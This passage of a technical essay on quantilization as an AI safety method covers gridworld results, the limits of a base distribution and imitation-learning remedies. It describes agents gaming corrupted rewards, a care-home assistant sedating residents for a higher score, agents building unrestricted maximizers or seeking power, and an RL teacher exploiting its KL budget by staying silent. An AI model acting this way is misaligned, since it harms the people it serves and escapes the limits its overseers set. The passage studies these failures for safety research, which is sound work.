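They tested the simpler idea in a gridworld of 25 tiles. The grid had one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Empty tiles gave 0.1. The agents could move in four directions or stay put, and each ran 100 times, for one million steps per run.

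They compared the quantilizing agent with two versions of Q-learning, a method that learns how much future reward to expect from each action. The standard version took a random action 10 percent of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The softmax version chose at random but favoured actions with higher estimates. Each cell gives the average observed reward, then the average true reward.

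| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.923 / 0.009 | 0.921 / 0.031 | 0.924 / 0.009 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.671 / 0.035 | 0.671 / 0.074 | 0.657 / 0.111 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.2 | 0.838 / 0.378 | 0.934 / 0.594 | 0.918 / 0.738 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.5 | 0.943 / 0.133 | 0.931 / 0.621 | 0.926 / 0.666 |
| Quantilizing, δ = 0.8 | 0.979 / 0.049 | 0.944 / 0.504 | 0.915 / 0.765 |

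Q-learning settled on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agents observed similar rewards but usually earned far more true reward, especially with several goal tiles. Their results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.45, as one would expect when each run depends on a single random draw.

With two and four goal tiles, the results roughly match the theory. Only the goals and the corrupt tile clear any of the three thresholds, so the agent should choose a goal two times in three with two goal tiles and four times in five with four, for an average true reward of 0.60 and 0.72. With one goal tile, it should choose the goal half the time and earn about 0.45 at every threshold. The results of 0.133 and 0.049 are much too low to be due to chance over 100 runs, so the tested agent may not have followed the simple rule exactly. The theorem's guarantee does not cover these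 grids, because at a threshold of 0.5 it assumes that at least half the tiles are worth 0.5 or more, and at most 4 of the 25 are.

Drawing only once matters more when a single visit to a corrupt state is disastrous. With two goal tiles, an agent that draws once has a 1 in 3 chance of ever settling on the corrupt tile. An agent that drew again every thousand steps would have almost the same average reward but would almost certainly settle there eventually. Even the agent that draws once explores every tile first, including the corrupt one. In a care home, this exploration would include giving residents sedatives to find out how much reward that earns.

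### Building a maximizer

An agent can also escape a limit on its own choices by creating another agent without that limit. MIRI calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, since building a maximizer is a very effective way to get a good enough score. If the care home's assistant needs 80 points, it could get them by building a system that finds the best possible week.

MIRI answers that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice without being a good way to quantilize. If staff would hand the home over to an unrestricted maximizer once in a billion plans, a quantilizer at q = 1 percent does so at most once in ten million. The same reasoning applies to seizing money or computers that would help with almost any goal. The cost bound also covers the later harm, because f scores a plan by its real consequences, including whatever a successor does.

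The reply fails if γ makes such plans common. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) studies decision rules whose choices shift when their goals change, and argues that many of them tend to favour actions that keep more outcomes within reach. One case is a quantilizer whose base distribution γ is uniform over the available outcomes. Suppose the agent must acquire more computers to reach 990 of 1,000 possible outcomes. A uniform γ gives those outcomes 99 percent of the probability. If the goal is unrelated to which outcomes those are, they also make up 99 percent of the top slice on average, whatever the value of q. Acquiring computers is bizarre only compared with what people do, and a uniform distribution contains no information about that.

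A γ based on human behavior can fail here too. Suppose it comes from software engineers, and 1 in 20 of them would give a scheduling problem to an optimization program. At q = 5 percent, a quantilizer might do this every time. Most such programs are narrow and harmless, so safety depends on people rarely using the dangerous ones and on γ reflecting that rarity. A base distribution that records only "used an optimizer" would count a timetable solver and an unrestricted maximizer as the same ordinary choice.

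The engineers may also never build an unrestricted maximizer, yet routinely carry out every step needed to build one. They rent computers, collect data, train models and give programs access to accounts. An agent that quantilizes each step separately could combine these steps and build a maximizer, just as the care home's assistant combined the ten steps towards sedation. If the agent instead made a single draw over complete projects at q = 10 percent, it would build the maximizer at most ten times as often as the engineers do.

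## What must be true of the base distribution, and how it could be checked

A quantilizer can multiply the harm in its base distribution, γ, by 1/q, so a γ that is only as good as ordinary practice may be too dangerous to use. Designers therefore need an exact standard for γ and a way to test γ against it.

### When a base distribution is safe

Let H be the largest average loss per decision that people would accept from the system. Write c⁺ for the cost of a plan, counted as zero if g underrates the plan, so that hidden benefits cannot cancel hidden harms. The base distribution is safe for a fraction q if

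E_γ[c⁺] ≤ q · H.

The quantilizer then loses at most H on average, by the cost bound. The condition also limits how often disasters can happen, because losses of s points or more in over H/s of all decisions would push the average above H. If H is 2 points, a loss of 50,000 points or more can happen in at most 1 in 25,000 decisions.

The costs in this definition are those that arise when the AI carries out the plan in its actual working conditions. The same plan may have a different cost when a staff member carries it out.

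In the care home, a staff plan causes an average loss of 0.0198 points. If H is 2 points, γ is safe at q = 1 percent, where the loss is at most 1.98 points, but not at q = 0.5 percent.

In 2015 Taylor suggested another way to measure a plan's cost, by how much worse it is than doing nothing. This measure doesn't involve g, so a check of γ stays valid when the developers retrain the learned concept. But it is stricter than necessary, because it counts harmful plans that g would reject anyway.

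### A dangerous distribution with an ordinary sample

Adding the heart medicine plan, which has a probability of 1 in a million and a cost of 50,000 points, brings the average cost to about 0.07. γ is therefore no longer safe at any q below about 3.5 percent.

The medicine plan is missing from 99 in 100 random samples of 10,000 staff plans, and those samples look just like ones from a home where nobody would write such a plan. In the remaining sample, a single copy adds 5 points to the average cost, which is 100 times the plan's true contribution. The sample average is therefore nearly always too low and occasionally far too high.

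### How many clean plans a designer needs

The designers can more easily test how often γ leaves the region of agreement. Suppose careful judges examine n plans drawn at random from γ and find none outside the region. If each plan has probability ε of falling outside, the chance of this result is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when ε is about 3/n. The designers can therefore be 95 percent confident that ε is no higher than about 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

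Dividing by q gives a limit of 3/(n · q) on the quantilizer's exit probability. The table shows how many clean plans this requires.

| Fraction q | Clean plans needed to hold exits to 1% | Clean plans needed to hold exits to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| One in a million | 300 million | 3 billion |

Cutting q tenfold requires testing ten times as many plans. A γ that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. At q = 1 percent, holding exits to 1 percent requires ε to be at most 1 in 10,000. If the true ε is half that, a sample of 30,000 plans will contain no exits only about 22 percent of the time. γ would need an ε of about 1 in 600,000 to pass 95 percent of the time.

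Current safety tests are much smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same statistics to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful output from AI models. The largest has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result still allows a harm rate as high as 0.14 percent. If a base distribution had that exit probability, a quantilizer at q = 1 percent could have an exit probability of up to 14 percent. A model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 prompts would pass StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts, 73 percent of the time.

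The prompts in such sets also aren't drawn at random from ordinary use, so a rate measured on them isn't the ε in the formula. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) notes that existing test cases for AI systems often have a different distribution from the one a system will meet in operation. A care home that tested γ on plans from its complaints file would have this problem.

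The formula also assumes independent draws. If 30 staff members write 1,000 plans each, the 30,000 plans sample the habits of only 30 people. If 1 person in 50 has a dangerous habit, there is a 55 percent chance that none of the 30 has it, however many plans they write.

In practice, testers find failures, fix them and continue. If they restart the count after every failure, they get several chances at a lucky clean run, and the 3/n rule becomes too optimistic. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) instead keeps a running upper limit on the probability that the next case will reveal a failure nobody has seen before. With high probability, this limit holds throughout testing, so the testers can stop once it is low enough. The care home's testers could find the sedation plan, block it and keep looking for other failures. If they retrained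 g instead, they would need to test again, because the new g might incorrectly score plans that the old one scored correctly.

### Disasters too rare for the sample

A clean sample limits the total probability of all the exits it missed, but not their severity. If no exit can cost more than D points, n clean plans leave an average cost of up to 3D/n. To meet the definition of safe, the designers need

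n ≥ 3D/(q · H).

With D at 50,000, H at 2 and q at 1 percent, this comes to 7.5 million clean plans. If the designers can't name a worst case, no number of clean plans is enough. A plan with a probability of 1 in 10n is missing from about 90 percent of samples of size n, and the designers can't tell from those samples whether it would upset one resident or kill fifty.

Engineers sometimes estimate rare extremes, such as floods, by fitting a curve to the worst cases on record and extending it. This works if the extreme case is a larger version of the milder ones. A plan that withholds heart medicine isn't a larger version of a dull timetable, so records of dull timetables don't help predict it.

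Testers can also search for dangerous plans directly. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Yoshua Bengio argues that the law should require tests that look for bad behaviour, but that such tests are not sufficient because they provide only one-sided evidence. If a search finds the medicine plan, the designers have a problem to fix, but if it finds nothing, the testers may just have looked in the wrong places.

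The most reliable remedy is to reduce D. If the assistant has no access to medicine orders or other dangerous controls, and its worst remaining plan loses 200 points, the requirement falls from 7.5 million clean plans to 30,000. MIRI mentions Taylor's related proposal, "targeted-impact" quantilization, in which the designers require the system to have low impact only within a restricted domain they specify.

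### Judges who see only descriptions

These sample sizes assume that the judges recognize every exit. If they notice only 1 exit in 10, the designers need ten times as many clean plans for the same limit. If they never notice a certain kind of exit, no sample will reveal it, however large. The pointers problem, which made it hard to train g, therefore also makes it hard to check γ.

Suppose the judges see photographs and news reports of each plan's results. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth notes that a person may well rate a world low if its news reports show mass graves. An AI that learns from this rating may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. A check of γ can go wrong in the same way. If the care home counts a plan as harmful only when a family complains, it will approve every plan whose victims have no family or can't describe what happened to them.

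The judges could instead read the plans and predict the consequences. Wentworth gives three reasons why this can fail. People cannot work through all the effects of an action, their picture of the world may be wrong, and some actions may not fit into that picture, just as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a premodern thinker's view of the world. These problems are fairly small for a weekly timetable but would be severe for a γ made up of plans for a new biotechnology company.

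Designers can estimate how much the judges miss by secretly adding harmful plans to the sample and counting how many the judges catch. But the estimate covers only the kinds of harm the designers have thought of. The judges might catch 90% of the planted plans and still miss every plan that is harmful in a way nobody anticipated.

However, staff do not usually write plans to deceive a judge, so most of their plans are about as good as they look, and the remaining danger comes from the few that are worse.

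### Behavior that people already live with

Perhaps nobody has to judge the plans one by one. If γ is what care home staff already do, the world already contains all its consequences, including those no judge would notice. People can see that life with care homes is tolerable without understanding their own values. Paul Christiano's *Against mimicry* describes a similar attraction of pure imitation, based on a simple argument that people can easily understand. A system that never does anything its user wouldn't do won't plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place.

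Past practice also provides a far larger sample than any panel of judges could, made up of real outcomes instead of descriptions. If 10,000 homes each carried out one plan a week for ten years, that would be 5.2 million plans. If none of them led to a mass poisoning, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of about 1 in 1.7 million on the probability of one per plan.

This is a strong argument for plain imitation, but a weaker one for quantilization. At q = 1 percent, the limit becomes about 1 in 17,000 per plan. If all 10,000 homes used the assistant every week, that would allow a mass poisoning roughly every two weeks. The true rate could be far lower, but we can't tell from the record of the past ten years. A quantilizer can also make harms that people already tolerate intolerable by multiplying them. If staff plans cause one avoidable death per 100,000 weeks of care, the 10,000 homes have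 one such death every ten weeks, and a hundredfold increase would raise that to ten a week.

The argument also assumes that an action has the same effects whoever takes it.

### Actions that depend on unrecorded knowledge

People often act on information that an AI does not have. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from drone recordings of highway traffic. The drones record the cars' speeds and positions, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver watches. In a simplified version where every variable has two possible values, the driver always responds correctly to the light and earns the full reward of 1. A system that perfectly copies how often the driver accelerates, given the recorded speeds and positions, earns 0.5 because it cannot time its actions to the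 light.

Missing information can also make a safe γ unsafe. Suppose that in 5 percent of staff plans, a resident with dementia walks to the lake without a helper, but only on days when his daughter goes with him. The records don't mention the daughter. An imitator would also send him without a helper in 5 percent of its plans, usually alone. Staff never send him out alone, but the AI would do so in nearly 5 percent of its plans even before any optimization. If g rates these plans highly because they save staff time, a quantilizer at q = 10 percent might choose them half the time.

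Christiano considers this a minor objection to imitation, because the AI can predict what a person would do given the sensor readings it has. The driving example shows that this prediction is not enough, because the copying system makes it and still fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation succeeds if the imitator has all the information the expert's choice depended on. For other cases, they give an exact test of whether imitation is possible, but the test requires a causal diagram of the task.

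Another remedy is to infer the missing information. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) uses the history of a task to estimate what the expert could see, and its method beat earlier ones in simulations. In the care home, a visitors' book might show that the daughter had arrived. This remedy helps only if the history contains such a trace. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that recordings are often useless for imitation if the hidden factors are distributed differently in them than in the real world. This could happen in the care home if the daughter has moved away since the staff wrote their plans.

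The care home could avoid the problem by asking staff to write plans using only the information on the assistant's screen. Staff would then probably give the resident a helper whenever they couldn't tell if his daughter was coming. But they have never run a home this way, so the ten-year safety record doesn't cover these plans, and someone has to check that they are safe.

### Different abilities, more copies and new conditions

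An AI may also be unable to do what a person does. In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in 3 seconds and succeeds 95 percent of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as a person does. By several natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best if it fails every time. People want it to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does, so a quantilizer with this γ could not choose slow stacking at any value of q. If it drew the 3-second plan and tried it, it might drop the blocks, so the designers have to judge that plan by what the robot would actually do.

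Greater ability causes trouble too. Staff behaviour is safe partly because colleagues notice when a nurse's new routine turns out badly and stop it. An assistant that runs 10,000 homes could introduce the same routine in all of them before the first report arrives. With ε at 1 in 10,000 and q at 1 percent, the limit allows 100 exits a week across the homes, compared with about one for the staff.

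Copies can also do harm together that none would do alone. Suppose 3 percent of homes normally order from a certain supplier each week. A quantilizer at q = 10 percent could raise this to 30 percent, so that 3,000 homes place the same order and hospitals run short. Each order is ordinary, so checking one home's plans would find nothing wrong. To cover such cases, the designers would have to define γ over the joint behaviour of all the homes, for which there are very few independent samples.

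Past safety is also evidence only about past conditions. Morning walks in the garden may be harmless for ten years and then deadly in an unprecedented heatwave. Staff would probably cancel them, but a γ copied from old timetables would still include them. Even a γ that matches what people would do may fail in extreme situations. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, a discussion of imitation as a route to safe AI, warns that people may not be safe in unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them would have the same defect. For example, nobody knows what people would do with complete power over everyone else, because no one has ever had it.

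### What counts as one action

The designers must also decide what γ is a distribution over. A care robot's γ could cover single motor commands, messages to staff, weekly plans or rules for a whole year. Carey notes that in a multi-step task, the theory applies only if an "action" means a complete policy. The table compares the choices for q = 1 percent, assuming the robot moves ten times a second.

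| One action | What the cap limits | Time to collect 30,000 cases | What the judges must assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor command | Each movement | 50 minutes for one robot | Whether one movement is harmful |
| Message | Each message | About 10 months at 100 a day | What readers will do because of it |
| Weekly plan | Each week | A year for about 580 homes | The effects of a whole week |
| Policy for a year | The year as a whole | A year for 30,000 homes | The effects of a whole year |

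Short actions are easy to sample and judge, but testing them reveals little about safety, because harmless movements can add up to a dangerous act. People want a guarantee for a whole year, which is far harder to test. A weekly plan is a reasonable compromise when weeks have little effect on one another.

Messages raise a separate difficulty because their effects depend on the reader. A suggestion to change the medicine round may be safe while a doctor reviews it, but dangerous if staff stop reading the assistant's suggestions closely. A certificate for γ would therefore hold only while the review continues.

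The level of detail matters as well. A designer might let the quantilizer choose among brief descriptions, such as "a trip to the seaside", and have another system fill in the rest. If that system draws the details from γ, given the description, the guarantee survives. Let y be the description and x the complete plan. Then

Q(x) = Q(y) · γ(x|y) ≤ γ(y) · γ(x|y)/q = γ(x)/q.

If the second system searches for the details that score highest under g, the cap no longer limits how likely the complete plan is. The trip may be only ten times as likely as under γ, but the second system could add a sedative for the bus ride, which almost no member of staff would have planned. The judges would therefore have to check complete plans, even if the quantilizer chooses only among one-line descriptions.

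## Where a base distribution could come from

A designer can copy the base distribution γ from records of what people did, learn it with a model that predicts what people do, or construct it by a rule. These sources differ in how much evidence they give that harmful plans are rare, and in how much their best plans improve on what people normally do.

### Records of what people did

The care home could define γ by giving every plan in its files the same probability, which doesn't require a model of its staff. Staff carried out each of these plans, so the home knows roughly how they turned out.

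The main weakness is the small number of records. Suppose the home has 1,000 plans on file, and staff write the sedation plan once in 10,000. The files probably don't contain it, in which case a quantilizer can never choose it. If they contain one copy, that copy is among the ten plans left at q = 1 percent, and the quantilizer chooses it 1 time in 10. Averaged over all the files the home might have had, the probability is 1 in 100, which equals the limit of ε/q. But the home has only one set of files, so its actual risk is either zero or 10 percent. Staff can at least read the ten plans before using any of them.

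Ranking the records by score also mixes good planning with luck, since residents look more content in weeks when nobody is ill. *Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) avoids this by comparing each recorded action with what the same people tended to do in the same situation. It keeps the actions whose estimated value is above a chosen quantile and trains a network to imitate them. The paper recommends the method for tasks where the recorded behaviour is safe but actions outside the data may not be.

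Records also limit how good a plan can be. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), demonstrations have to come from experts, and even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. A quantilizer that draws from records can beat the average member of staff, but not the best plan on file. Suppose an outstanding week takes ten independent good choices, each of which staff make 10 percent of the time. Such a week is as rare as the ten-step sedation plan, so no archive will include either. A model of the staff could produce both, but a q small enough to select the outstanding week would give no protection against the sedation plan.

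### A predictor with nothing left to choose from

A model trained to predict the staff can supply as many plans as the quantilizer needs, but if it predicts very well, selection adds almost nothing. Suppose it assigns 99.9 percent probability to one timetable from Maria, who plans the home's week. All other plans together then make up 0.1 percent of γ. Even if they all score higher, they fill only 1 percent of the slice at q = 10 percent, so the quantilizer chooses Maria's timetable at least 99 percent of the time. A worse predictor leaves more to choose from, but the extra plans come from its errors, and Maria's good record is no evidence that those plans are safe.

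Maria could deliberately pick a plan at random. She would then have to decide which plans to include and how likely to make each one, which is the original problem of constructing γ.

A more promising answer starts from the fact that people often leave a plan unwritten because they never thought of it, not because they rejected it. The designers could use the model to predict what Maria would write if she saw the options in a different order, if the room were slightly warmer, or if a random word had just crossed her mind. Together, the predictions form a distribution of plans she might easily have written, which excludes any plan she would firmly reject in all these circumstances. Some of the changes could make her decisions worse, as a warm room might if she is deciding whether residents need coats, so the designers have to choose different changes for different tasks.

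The designers could also withhold the writer's identity and let the model draw from the whole staff. If 30 people each have one settled plan, a quantilizer at q = 10 percent copies the three people whose plans score highest under g. This works well if those three are the best planners, but not if they are the ones who care most about how the lounge looks in photographs. The designers should withhold only the writer's identity. If they also withhold facts about the residents, the model will send the man with dementia to the lake on days when his daughter is not there.

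### Prompting a language model for a better planner

A language model trained on human text can already predict what people would write. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (July 2022), Adam Jermyn examined using such a model as a base distribution. The designer writes a prompt that describes a task and says the writer is a good person who wants to accomplish it. Each continuation the model generates is then a sample from the base distribution γ. One danger is that the prompt also fits a writer who wrongly believes he is good.

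Jermyn argues that quantilizing such a model gains little. A single draw is about as safe and capable as a random good person, who is very unlikely to take over the world or solve problems in quantum chemistry. The designer can get more capability by asking for an extremely capable person, but capable people pose their own risks. In Jermyn's example, a biologist invents a very beneficial technology that happens to make engineered pandemics more likely.

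Instead of changing the prompt, the designer can draw 1/q continuations and keep the best. That continuation might come from the same biologist doing her best work, from one more gifted than anyone now alive, or from a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. The method also needs a lot of computing power, since 100 draws provide fewer than 7 bits of selection. Jermyn thinks it would probably be more effective to use that computing power to train a larger model for longer.

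If a prompt works like a condition on γ, it weakens the guarantee in the same way as selection does. Let A be the event that the writer has the requested ability. A plan and an able writer together can't be more likely than the plan alone, so

γ(x | A) ≤ γ(x)/γ(A).

A prompt for a planner as good as the best 1 in 1,000 can therefore make a harmful plan up to 1,000 times as likely. If the designers then quantilize at q = 1 percent, the upper limit rises to 100,000 times. Able planners may well be more careful than average ones, but to find out, the designers have to test the model with the prompt they intend to use.

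A reply to Jermyn's post objects to the comparison on the grounds that a quantilizer is meant to be safer than a system that does not imitate people at all, in cases where the training distribution is safe and the task needs little filtering. This seems right, and it means that the value of quantilization depends on the alternative. A care home that is content with ordinary plans should sample from the language model and skip the selection. A home that would otherwise use a planner trained only to maximize g has much more to gain from quantilization.

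To save computing power, the reply also suggests training a second model on the selected plans. That model would imitate the plans imperfectly, as Carey's networks did, so the cap of 1/q might not hold. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, still describes training a quantilizer as an open problem.

Prompting may elicit abilities well beyond those of the people in the training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that ordinary imitation gives no reason to expect more ability than the imitated people had. A predictive model, however, can describe more capable people, because it may predict that they would exist under some condition. It still cannot exceed what some conceivable human could do. These hypothetical people have no safety record, because nobody has observed them at work.

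Another commenter proposed raising the standard gradually, by training the model on its own outputs until its representation of a pretty good biologist improves. Small steps might avoid a sudden switch from a human writer to an artificial one. Jermyn did not find this very comforting, because a continuous path could lead from the median human to a dangerous, misaligned model.

### What the model has learned to imitate

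A pretrained language model predicts documents, few of which are written by care home staff. Its continuation may be in the voice of a nurse, a villain from a novel, a helpful AI or a murderous one. An AI voice is more likely after a prompt for "the assistant's plan for the week" than after a prompt for the head nurse's plan.

Text written by other AI systems is a particular problem for quantilization. Even if the model imitates its training text faithfully, γ will contain plans produced by maximizers. Suppose 1 plan in 1,000 in the training text comes from a system trained to please raters. That system has already searched for high ratings, so its plans will tend to rank near the top under g. If the quantilizer keeps the top 1 percent and all these plans fall within it, they make up a tenth of what it keeps.

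Developers can change the mix of pretraining text. There is so little text in which AI systems behave well that adding more is easier than removing a large share of the text in which they behave badly. Changing the data throughout pretraining also has a more thorough effect than a short round of training at the end. But the resulting base distribution γ partly reflects what the developers chose to add, so the record of human behaviour is weaker evidence that γ is safe.

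Chat models are even further from a sample of human writing. Their developers train them to leave out irrelevant and unhelpful content, and one long answer often combines information that a pretrained model would spread over several answers. This makes the answers better but less varied. The care home would have to compare plans from any of these models with plans its staff wrote for the same week to find out how closely the model matches the staff.

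### What a careful imitator cannot rule out

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even an ideal imitator trained only on clean data from trustworthy people can give non-negligible probability to actions those people would never take.

Part of the reason is that training penalizes an imitator heavily for giving very low probability to something people did, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something people never do. If no member of staff would ever sedate the residents and the imitator gives sedation a probability of 1 in 10,000, the probabilities it gives to real plans fall by only one part in 10,000. A search for high-scoring plans can then select sedation despite its low probability.

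The proof uses an imitator that applies Bayes' rule to every computer program that might describe the staff. It gives shorter programs more weight at the start, reduces the weight of those that predict badly, and averages all their predictions. Any program that fits the records has a variant with an added clause, such as "after the first night-time power cut, do whatever scores highest". If the home has never had a power cut at night, the variant has predicted everything exactly as well as the original, so no evidence counts against the clause.

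If the clause adds Δ bits to a program, the altered version keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the original, and this holds for every program the imitator considers. After the power cut, the imitator therefore gives the high-scoring behaviour a probability of roughly 2^−Δ or more. Δ is small if the event and the scoring rule are both simple to describe, and it does not depend directly on how many ordinary weeks the imitator has seen.

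Cohen and colleagues apply this to KL penalties, but it affects a quantilizer similarly. With Δ at 20 bits, the imitator assigns the high-scoring policy a probability of about one in a million. A quantilizer over complete policies could then choose it about 1 time in 10,000 at q = 1 percent, and every time at q = one in a million. Taylor's bound still holds, but it compares the quantilizer with the imitator, while the evidence of safety is about the staff, who never choose this policy.

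More training data does not help much. It makes the simplest event that has never happened slightly more complex to describe, which raises Δ. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions even though their developers have enormous datasets.

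### The silent teacher

The ideal imitator is impossible to compute, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They set up conversations in which an agent played a teacher and the pretrained model played the student. The agent's reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies, as scored by a second model. The agent started from the pretrained model's behaviour and had a fixed budget for departing from it, of either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence over a whole conversation. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.)

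The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing. The student then tended to stay silent too, which the scoring model rated as neutral, for a reliable 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its divergence budget on the first few empty replies. After that, the pretrained model itself predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it stayed silent only part of the time. In transcript comparisons, GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85 percent of cases and to the 20-nat agent in 89 percent.

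A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". They did not check the data, so this is a guess, but if they are right, the pretrained model makes this behaviour more likely than people do. The experiment shows that optimization can find an odd, simple pattern to which an imitator gives too much probability. A quantilizer with q at 1 in 22,000 always stays within the same 10-nat budget, so the budget alone would not prevent it from finding such a pattern too. The experiment doesn't show that high-scoring behaviour is generally simple, since silence would be simple whatever the reward.

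### Asking for help when the imitator is unsure

One remedy is an imitator that deliberately underestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take each action. Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda describe it in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of the most plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three models of the care home staff assign the music group 9, 10 and 12 percent, and sedation 0, 0.01 and 0.2 percent. The imitator uses 9 percent for the music group and 0 for sedation. Its probabilities then add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks a person what to do.

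If the true description of the staff, μ, is in the set, the imitator's probability m(x) for a plan can never exceed μ(x). With a suitable threshold for admission, the description stays in the set forever with probability as close to one as the designer likes. A quantilizer that uses m as its base distribution then satisfies

Q(x) ≤ m(x)/q ≤ μ(x)/q.

This restores the guarantee relative to the staff. If the plans that the models agree on have a total probability below q, the quantilizer passes the missing share of decisions to a person. A plan that staff would never write has a probability of zero, so the quantilizer never selects it.

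Questions become rarer over time. The sum of the cubes of the probabilities of asking is finite over an infinite future, so the probability can exceed 10 percent only finitely many times. The result on consequences assumes that the world reacts the same way to an action no matter who takes it, which is not true of an assistant that runs 10,000 homes at once.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation. Cohen and colleagues mention using a group of trained models in place of the full set. Where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour may limit how far a system can surpass people.

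Related designs let the agent pursue a reward and fall back on people. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), a pessimistic agent consults a mentor less and less often while doing at least about as well as the mentor. The agent is expected to surpass some mentors significantly, but the paper supports this only with informal arguments and a toy case. The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) tries to follow a mentor's policy and asks for help when it is uncertain. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves that its agent's optimizing policy will not cause a given simple event until a mentor has caused it. For example, this guarantee no longer covers sedation once a mentor has sedated a resident. The paper leaves computable versions and unsafe successor agents to future work.

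A method that works with existing models is consensus sampling, from *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025). It needs k models, of which at least s are safe, and nobody has to know which ones. Each round picks a model at random, draws an output y from it and accepts that output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for y) / (average of all k probabilities for y).

If nothing passes in R rounds, the system gives no answer. The chance that one round returns y equals the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to y, which is no higher than the average among the safe models. Over R rounds, the system is therefore at most R times as likely to produce a harmful output as an average safe model. With three models, two of them safe, the system never returns a plan that two of the models never produce, however likely the third is to produce it.

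A quantilizer that uses these outputs as its γ gets a cap of R/q relative to the safe models, provided that it also counts a missing answer as an outcome. The method does not protect against a flaw that all the models share, and a shared flaw is likely if they learned from the same text. Models also rarely agree on the exact wording of a long plan, so the system may often give no answer. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) adds that the protection weakens sharply if an adversary controls the unsafe models, and proposes tracking acceptance probabilities and excluding suspicious models.

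### Distributions built by rule

A designer could skip imitation and give every plan the same probability. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* proves that quantilizers with this base distribution tend to favour acquiring resources. The paper conjectures that the result extends to any base distribution γ that makes every option in the larger group, which resources open up, at least as likely as every option in the smaller group. The conjecture may not cover a human γ, because people rarely take the options that give them great power.

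The designer could instead make plans with large side effects less likely, for example by giving less weight to plans that change how well the agent could achieve other goals. This doesn't require a model of people. But harmful plans can still be drawn often if there are enough of them. If each harmful plan has a millionth of the weight of a harmless one, but there are a million times as many harmful plans, half of all draws will be harmful. The measure of side effects can also miss what people care about. For example, sedating the residents takes away their choices while barely changing the assistant's options.

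The designers could also start from a policy with a good record and sample small variations of it. For the care home, γ could be a distribution over versions of last month's timetable with one or two changes. The record is good evidence about these versions if small changes to a plan have small effects. But changing "with a helper" to "without a helper" alters only one word and can have a large effect, so the designers need to measure distance by consequences. Each draw also improves the plan only slightly, and repeated draws could lead step by step to the home full of artificial companions.

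In some tasks, designers can check the actions directly. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, train a system to imitate drivers and add a layer that maps every action into a set of safe ones. An action counts as safe if the car would still have a fallback manoeuvre that avoids harm, even in the worst case. They test a sample of actions, then extend the results to nearby actions using limits on how quickly the outcome can change. When the layer is used from the start of training, the imitation error grows in proportion to the length of the task, whereas adding it only afterwards can make the error grow with the square of the length. The method suits driving because engineers can define a collision, but no one can define every harm to a resident in the same way.

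### Letting feedback revise what counts as safe

Abram Demski proposed in 2018 that a system could learn the safe distribution. In *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda from 2020, he argues that we can learn a lot from people's behaviour about how they should behave, but nobody can learn norms from behaviour alone. People also teach by calling things good or bad. The care home's γ could then change when staff say that something they often do is wrong.

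Learning a safe distribution requires a search, which can exploit errors just as a search for plans can. Demski proposes quantilizing that search too. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the system chooses among programs that answer questions. People supply an initial distribution over these programs and an initial way to score them, and the system quantilizes to produce a new distribution. In each later round, the system draws two programs independently, uses one to get a safe distribution over programs and the other to get a way to score them, then quantilizes again. This repeats until another round changes nothing. No program evaluates itself, and human feedback always shapes the first round, though programs in later rounds can interpret that feedback less literally.

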